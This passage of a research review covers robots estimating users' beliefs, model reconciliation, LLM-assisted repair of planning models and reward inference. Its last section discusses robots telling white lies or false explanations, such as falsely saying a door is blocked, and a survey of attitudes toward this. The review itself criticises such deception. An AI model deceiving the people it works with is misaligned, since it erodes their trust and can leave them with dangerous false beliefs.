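In one of their problems, a traveller in city A has to reach city C. A bus runs from A to neighbouring B, and B is next to C, but nothing runs between B and C. Adding a taxi from B to C would solve the problem. So would adding a direct taxi from A to C, which aren't neighbours, or declaring that the traveller is already in another city that has a taxi to C. A search accepts all three changes, but only the first is reasonable. Caglar and colleagues therefore look for

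arg max P(M′ | M, U), taken over all changed models M′ that solve the problem

where M is the original model and U is the purpose of the change. The language model supplies the probability, and they tried three ways of using it:

- **Language model alone.** It reads the whole problem and proposes changes.
- **Search first.** A search collects changes that work, and the language model picks the most reasonable.
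- **Language model first.** It lists up to 20 changes, most reasonable first, and a search looks for the cheapest combination that works. Each change costs more than all those above it put together, as with costs of 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the search resorts to an implausible change only if the plausible ones aren't enough.

The researchers made solvable problems unsolvable by deleting one to four facts from the starting state. The program had to make the goal reachable in the first task and make a particular plan work in the second. The table gives GPT-4's results as percentages of all 564 problems in the first task and all 563 in the second.

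| Method | Goal: change works | Goal: works and is reasonable | Plan: change works | Plan: works and is reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 71% | 24% | 88% | 47% |
| Search first | 82% | 14% | 46% | 29% |
| Language model first | 48% | 10% | 67% | 49% |

The figures for "search first" are sums of the results for the five types of problem. The paper's own totals are lower than these sums.

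Caglar and colleagues didn't score search alone, because it treats all working changes as equally likely. But the "search first" row shows that search found at least one working change within its limits 82% of the time in the first task and 46% in the second. Every change it returned worked, but it often ran out of time or memory, or left the language model with no reasonable option to pick.

The researchers conclude that the language model did better alone than in either combination, but the table supports this less clearly. Search found more working changes in the first task, and putting the language model first produced slightly more reasonable ones in the second. The researchers suggest adding a check to the language model, since a program can quickly test whether a proposed change works.

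These results can't be applied directly to people's beliefs, because the prompts asked for reasonable changes to the world, and a person may be wrong about a fact that is hard to change. The researchers decided which changes counted as reasonable. In the cleaning robot problems, moving a chair out of the way was reasonable but removing a wall wasn't. Yet the search-and-rescue commander could easily be unaware that a wall has collapsed.

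Newer language models are much better at a related task, repairing planning models that contain random errors. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, also provide the missing comparison with search alone. They scored repairs on 12 planning domains with F1, which is 1 when a program finds all the correct repairs and proposes no others. The best language model, GLM 5.2, scored 0.87, while GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 0.38. A search for the fewest changes scored 0.49.

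The search ignores the names of actions and facts, while a language model can use them to guess what an action should require. But the search's repairs passed every test of which plans should work and which should fail, whereas GLM 5.2's repairs passed 82% of the tests on average and only 6% in one domain. The benchmark is public, so the models' training data may also have included some of the correct versions. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher recommend using a language model to rank the repairs and a search to guarantee that they work, but they haven't built such a system yet.

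Even a perfect repair program would only turn a faulty model into a correct one, whereas the robot already has its own model, M^R, and has to guess how the person's version is faulty. A language model may supply the fact that a door has to be open before anyone can go through it, but nearly every user knows that already, so it's unlikely to be what the user has got wrong. The language model's failures might be more informative. If it fails to predict from the word "move" that Fetch must tuck its arm first, a new operator may not guess it either. A designer would have to test this idea on real operators.

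### What the person saw or was told

A language model's general knowledge is most useful for identifying common misconceptions. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes eight kinds that recur in users' conversations with a programming assistant. A language model flagged conversations that might contain misconceptions, and human reviewers who checked 754 of them found at least one potential misconception in 450. The proportion among all users could be different, because the model had selected these conversations. The researchers had to infer the misconceptions from what users typed, without asking them what they believed.

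A robot could use a list like this for its first estimate of what a new user believes. But a language model's general knowledge doesn't include what a particular person has seen or heard. If the coffee robot told a customer yesterday why it takes two cups, the customer probably still knows, but the model can't take that conversation into account unless the robot includes it in the prompt.

*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) separates these two kinds of knowledge. In its simulation, a person comes home to find that their children have held a party and moved most of the household's objects. A robot follows the person and estimates where they believe each object is. It starts with the tidy layout the person remembers and updates the estimate with what it infers they have seen, based on their position, the direction they are facing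 and the walls in the way. When the robot loses sight of the person, it assumes they took a short path to where it next sees them. Its estimates of where the person thought each object was had an average error of about 0.36 metres.

The language model takes part only then. It receives an activity, such as cooking, and a list of objects whose locations the person seems to have wrong, and it picks the ones it considers relevant to the activity. When Kolb and colleagues asked about one object at a time and prompted the model to reason, 77% of its picks were relevant, but it found only 41% of the relevant objects. When they gave it the whole list at once, it found 86% of the relevant objects, but only 56% of its picks were relevant. They prefer the first method because they expect people to dislike incorrect recommendations more than missing ones.

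The simulated person noticed everything in view, which real people don't. The robot would also miss anything the person learned out of its sight. If one of the children had phoned to say where the pans were, the robot would tell the person something they already knew.

A robot that can identify a false belief still has to decide whether it matters. In an example from *MindHelper* (2026), a person named David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot says nothing until he fails to find the apple, then brings it to him from the refrigerator. In *MindPower* (2025), people did better overall than vision-language models on tasks that included correcting another agent's false belief. *MindPower* also notes that a model can misinterpret the original scene and still give the right help if it knows where the object is now. So a robot that brings David the apple may not know where he thought it was,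 although it would need to know that to explain why it went to the refrigerator.

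## What goes wrong when the estimate is wrong

A planner gives no warning when its model of the person's beliefs, M_h^R, is wrong, whether that model was estimated or written by hand. The robot may then choose a plan or explanation that suits beliefs the person doesn't hold.

### Three routes

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by route A, B or C. The robot estimates that the person wrongly believes A is blocked but is right about everything else. In fact, the person knows A is open but wrongly believes C is a shortcut.

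| | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's model (M^R) | 10 | 12 | 15 | A |
| Robot's estimate of M_h^R | Blocked | 12 | 15 | B |
| What the person believes (M_h^R) | 10 | 12 | 8 | C |

If the robot tries to do what the person expects, it takes B. B costs 2 more than necessary, and it still surprises the person, who expected C. It surprises them more than A would have, because they think B costs 4 more than the best route and A only 2 more.

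The robot could instead take A and explain itself. Its search for the smallest explanation returns "A is open", which the person already knows, so C still looks better to them. They need to hear that C costs 15, but the search can't propose that fact because M^R and the estimate give C the same cost.

The options can be compared by adding the cost of the route, 1 for each fact the robot states, and how much worse the route seems to the person than the best one. This sum is a simple version of the objective that Sreedharan and colleagues use to balance the costs of acting, communicating and looking odd.

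| What the robot does | Total it predicts | Actual total |
|---|---|---|
| Takes B, says nothing | 12 + 0 + 0 = 12 | 12 + 0 + 4 = 16 |
| Takes C, says nothing | 15 + 0 + 3 = 18 | 15 + 0 + 0 = 15 |
| Takes A, says nothing | ∞ | 10 + 0 + 2 = 12 |
| Takes A, says "A is open" | 10 + 1 + 0 = 11 | 10 + 1 + 2 = 13 |
| Takes A, says "C costs 15" | ∞ | 10 + 1 + 0 = 11 |
| Takes A, states all three costs | 10 + 3 + 0 = 13 | 10 + 3 + 0 = 13 |

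The robot chooses A with the message "A is open", expecting a total of 11, and gets 13. It would have done better to ignore the person's beliefs and take A in silence, and the best option is one it had ruled out.

Some mistakes are less harmful. If the person had thought C cost 11, they would already have expected A, and telling them "A is open" would only have wasted their time.

### Needless detours and redundant explanations

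A detour is worthwhile only if it matches what the person expects. In the 2018 map study, plans that already looked optimal to participants had nearly three times the cost of the robot's own best plans. If the robot had been wrong about what was on their maps, it might have followed a higher-cost plan that still didn't match their expectations.

A redundant explanation does less harm, but it can obscure the facts that matter. The book's warning that such explanations may reduce trust is a conjecture. The closest evidence is the experiment by Soni and colleagues, in which conformant explanations worked less well than personalised ones.

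### Explanations that leave the false belief in place

An explanation can be true and relevant to the robot's action, yet fail to correct the mistake that made the action puzzling. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* gives a warehouse example. An employee who has confused the codes on the boxes expects the robot to go to the docking station and is puzzled when it doesn't. Facts about the robot's route won't help, because the employee's mistake is about the codes.

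A robot can also confuse a person by underestimating what they know, so assuming that people know less is not always safe. An explanation that tells Fetch's operator only about the arm stops working if the operator later learns that the robot must lower its torso. The explanation fails in the same way if the operator already knew this but the robot's estimate of their knowledge left it out.

### False confidence and errors that build up

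Once the robot has said "A is open", its estimate of the person's model is identical to M^R, so it has no reason to mention C again. If A closes the next day and the robot reports this, it will take B without further explanation, and the person will again wonder why it didn't take C.

Noticing the person's surprise may not help. Suppose the robot considers only two possibilities, that the person accepted its message or that they still think A is blocked, and initially gives the second a probability of 10%. Suppose also that taking A would surprise 10% of people who accepted the message and 90% of those who didn't. (These numbers are invented.) After two surprised reactions, the probability that the person thinks A is blocked is

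0.1 × 0.9² / (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²) = 0.9

The robot is now 90% sure that the person holds a belief they never held. It may repeat that A is open, or decide that this person doesn't trust its messages, which would distort every later estimate. The surprise did indicate a problem, but the possible causes the robot considered didn't include the true one.

People can stop this if the robot lets them reply. The book describes RADAR, a planning assistant that lets fire commanders accept or reject each fact in an explanation. In one example, RADAR tells a commander that the fire chief must be alerted before anyone deploys rescuers or big fire engines. The commander agrees about the rescuers but not the engines, and RADAR corrects its own model and makes a new plan. In the route example, the reply "I knew that" would have revealed the robot's mistake immediately.

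RADAR also allows for M^R being wrong. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) argues that neither the person nor the robot is likely to start with a complete model of the task, and proposes letting either one start a dialogue to correct the other's model.

### Which guarantees survive

Telling the person everything in M^R works whatever they believed before, because the robot doesn't need an estimate to decide what to say. But the person must accept all of it and be able to plan with it. The message must also rule out what isn't in M^R. For example, someone who believes there is a fourth route, D, will still believe it after hearing the costs of the other three.

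Listing every difference between the two models can also fail, although the book counts such a list as a complete explanation. The robot can list only the differences between M^R and its estimate of the human's model. In the route example, the full list is "A is open", so it fails just as the minimal explanation does.

A minimally monotonic explanation keeps working whatever other true facts the person learns. It also works if the person already knew some of those facts, so it would have helped the Fetch operator who knew about the torso. It doesn't protect against the person being wrong about something the robot thinks they have right, such as the cost of C.

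A robot can also prepare for several candidate models. Sreedharan and colleagues define the robustness of an explanation as

R(𝓔) = Σ P(m), summed over the candidates m in which 𝓔 makes the plan optimal

A conformant explanation has a robustness of 1, but it can still fail if the person's true model isn't among the robot's candidates. Suppose the only candidates are "thinks A is blocked" and "has no false beliefs". The explanation "A is open" then has a robustness of 1, but it fails if the person actually thinks C costs 8. If q is the probability that the true model isn't among the candidates, the chance of success is only guaranteed to be at least (1 − q) · R(𝓔). Adding the candidate "thinks C costs 8" would solve the problem in this example, because the robot would then have to mention both A and C, although one of those facts would be redundant.

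A designer usually can't know q. Asking questions narrows down the candidates the robot already has, but a yes-or-no question about A won't reveal a false belief about C.

### What experiments have measured

No study appears to have deliberately given a robot a wrong estimate of what real people believe about it and measured the resulting detours, failed explanations and surprise. Recent work has mostly looked for ways to avoid the problem. For example, *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* avoids writing out M_h^R.

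The closest evidence compares cruder estimates with better ones. Soni and colleagues' robot did much worse when it used one labelling model for everybody than when it knew the user's type. Lee and colleagues' robot taught people better when it responded to their mistakes than when it assumed they had learned every lesson. But the first study used simulated users, and the better-taught group in the second also had more practice, so neither isolates the effect of a wrong estimate on real people.

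Researchers could fill this gap by adapting the 2018 map study. They would give participants one map and have the robot compute its explanations for a version of that map with one, two or three errors. The results would show how quickly people's judgements deteriorate and whether they notice that an explanation was meant for someone with different beliefs. As in the original study, participants might not fully believe the map on their screen, so the researchers would also have to ask them what they expected.

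### How much a small error matters

More precise results exist for a related problem, in which a robot watches what a person does and infers what they want. The robot needs a model of how the person acts, which belongs to M^H, not M_h^R. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan ask whether a small error in this model can make the inferred reward badly wrong.

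In the worst case, a small error in the model of how a person acts can cause a large error in the reward inferred from their behavior. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is provably a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error is more than half the largest possible. This can happen even when each demonstration is the action this person was most likely to take.

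In one example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. Someone with a reward parameter θ near 0 wants low numbers, and someone with θ near 1 wants high ones. This person wants low numbers but is irrationally drawn to a tiny interval around 1, and so chooses 1. The robot's model doesn't include this quirk, so the robot infers that the person wants high numbers. Narrowing the interval brings the person's behaviour closer to the model but doesn't correct the inference.

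Hong and colleagues consider this case contrived, because the quirk has to coincide exactly with the actions the robot saw. Under two further conditions, they prove a reassuring result:

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[D_KL(π\* ‖ π̃)]

Here θ\* is the true reward parameter, θ̃ is the inferred one, π\* is how the person acts, and π̃ is the robot's model of how they act. D_KL measures the difference between π\* and π̃, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The limit on the squared distance between θ\* and θ̃ is proportional to this average, so the average has to fall to a quarter of its value to halve the limit on the distance itself.

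One condition is that a single reward fits the demonstrations best. That often fails when the robot doesn't know the person's beliefs either, since different combinations of wants and beliefs can produce the same behaviour. The other is strong log-concavity, with c measuring its strength. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Making chocolate more rewarding, for instance, should never push a chocolate lover towards vanilla. This condition fails even in a nine-cell grid in the paper, where moving up is the best action when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

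For a person with false beliefs about how actions work, the paper also gives a limit on the model's error:

E[D_KL(π\* ‖ π̃)] ≤ 2|A| · R_max · Δ_P / (1 − γ)²

|A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward, γ the discount for later rewards, and Δ_P the largest difference between the transition probabilities the person believes in and those the robot's model assumes. The limit falls to zero as Δ_P does, but it can be very loose. In the paper's own grid worlds, with five actions, a reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, Δ_P is multiplied by at least 75,000. Even a difference of 0.01 would give a limit of 750, which tells a designer almost nothing about how accurate the model has to be.

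The experiments are more encouraging than the formula. The researchers trained a program to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander, then blended it with a near-optimal player to create models of varying accuracy. They used each model to infer where the person was trying to land. The inference improved as the model got closer to the real players, and no small error in the model made the inference much worse. However, the blends approached the players' behaviour in a straight line, whereas a designer who improves one part of a model may make another part worse.

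*Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that wrongly assuming that a person is mostly rational harmed inference far more than the person's irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to the only reward they can see. A robot that assumes they also saw a distant reward concludes that they value the nearby one nearly as much.

These limits don't apply directly to explicable planning, because a small change in a believed cost can change the expected plan. If the person thinks C costs 9.99, they expect C, and if they think it costs 10.01, they expect A. The estimate still predicts the route the person expects if every route's estimated cost is within ε of what the person believes and the best route's estimated cost is more than 2ε below any other's. In the robot's estimate, B costs 3 less than C, so errors below 1.5 would have been harmless. But false beliefs about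 facts tend to cause large errors in cost. The estimate for C was off by 7, and a mistaken belief that a route is blocked makes the error infinite.

### Working out what the person expected

A false belief about a robot can also lead people to give it the wrong instructions. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state. The supervisor wants the safe state but confuses the two switches, so they reward the robot for pressing the unsafe one.

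Changing the reward for pressing a switch wouldn't help, because any such reward that the supervisor considers correct makes the robot press the wrong one. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single "true" reward that works in both models. The example depends on attaching the reward to the press, and a supervisor who could reward the safe state itself would get the right result despite the confusion.

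Their remedy is to infer the outcomes that the supervisor expected and pursue those in M^R. They represent an expectation as a set of states with a limit on how often the robot should visit them, such as never for the unsafe state and more than never for the safe one. The method has four steps:

1. The robot works out which behaviour would be optimal for the stated reward in the person's model, M_h^R.
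2. It lists every state that no optimal behaviour there would visit, since the person may want to avoid these, and every state that all optimal behaviours would visit, since the person may want these.
3. It looks for behaviour in M^R that avoids everything on the first list and reaches everything on the second.
4. If it can't satisfy both lists, it asks the person about the states that conflict, for example "Do I need to avoid this?", and tries again.

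In simulated grid worlds, the robot asked an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions, depending on the type and size of the grid, and the method guaranteed that it never violated an expectation. A simplified version of inverse reward design, an earlier method that looks for one underlying reward, violated an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations. The comparison doesn't show how either method would work with people, because the simplified version wasn't allowed to ask questions and the program answered the main method's questions perfectly.

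The method also assumes that the robot knows M_h^R. If it wrongly thinks the supervisor understands the switches, it will conclude that they want the unsafe state and want to avoid the safe one. Pressing the wrong switch satisfies both supposed expectations, so the robot finds no conflict and asks no question. Expectation alignment thus addresses the person's false beliefs, but the robot's own false belief about the person can lead it to obey confidently when it should ask.

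*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this assumption by starting with a set of possible user models. In its example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum, expecting to cross the river and walk through the city centre. The tourist doesn't mention these sights because every route they know of passes them. A robot that knows about the metro could send the tourist underground, where they would see neither.

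The robot therefore searches each candidate model for bottlenecks, which are states that every path to the goal must pass through. It treats them as possible unstated goals and asks about them only if it can't include them all. On 8×8 grids, this took 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for asking about every bottleneck in three of the four environments. The tests were again simulated.

Tulli and colleagues point out that a designer could always include every possible model of how actions work. The candidates would then be guaranteed to include the true model, but almost any state would be a bottleneck in some model, and the robot would have to consider asking about nearly every state.

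### Explanations that work without being true

So far the robot's messages have all been true, because Chakraborti and colleagues restricted their search to changes that agree with M^R. Without this restriction, a robot could also lie. Kambhampati, for example, describes a personal assistant that tells white lies to get its user to eat healthily.

*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) describes a searcher who takes a winding route through a damaged building. A teammate with the original map asks why. An honest explanation has to mention several piles of rubble. The searcher could instead falsely say that a door is blocked, which is shorter and makes the route look sensible.

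They asked 147 people about this and similar cases. One group imagined lying to a human teammate, another judged a robot that lied to a human, and the third imagined lying to a robot. Support for the lie about the door was strongest in the third group, at about 60%. When participants learned that the teammate would probably find out, support disappeared, except among those who imagined lying to a robot.

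The clearest support in this work was for lying to a robot, and across all the scenarios people split into groups for and against. The book therefore overstates the support for robots that lie to people in citing the work as evidence that lay people seem open to deceptive agents when the deception is guaranteed to help the team. The questions also stated that the lie would work, which a robot can't guarantee if its estimate is wrong.

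Participants were more comfortable with a short explanation that was true but hadn't been used in the planning, namely that the building's left and right sides weren't connected in the upper part of the map. Only 15% of those with a human teammate opposed it. A robot that needs to be brief may therefore be able to summarise instead of lying.

Deception also threatens the assumption that people accept what the robot tells them. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare such deception with placebos, which depend on patients' trust in their doctors and may stop working once people widely know that doctors use them. A commander who catches a robot in one lie has reason to doubt its next report about a corridor, even if it is true.

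A lie can do harm even if no one discovers it. In the route example, "C is closed" would make A look best to the person just as effectively as "C costs 15". Each is a single change, so a search that counts only changes ranks them equally. If A and B later flood, a person who was told the lie will think there is no way out, even though C is open.
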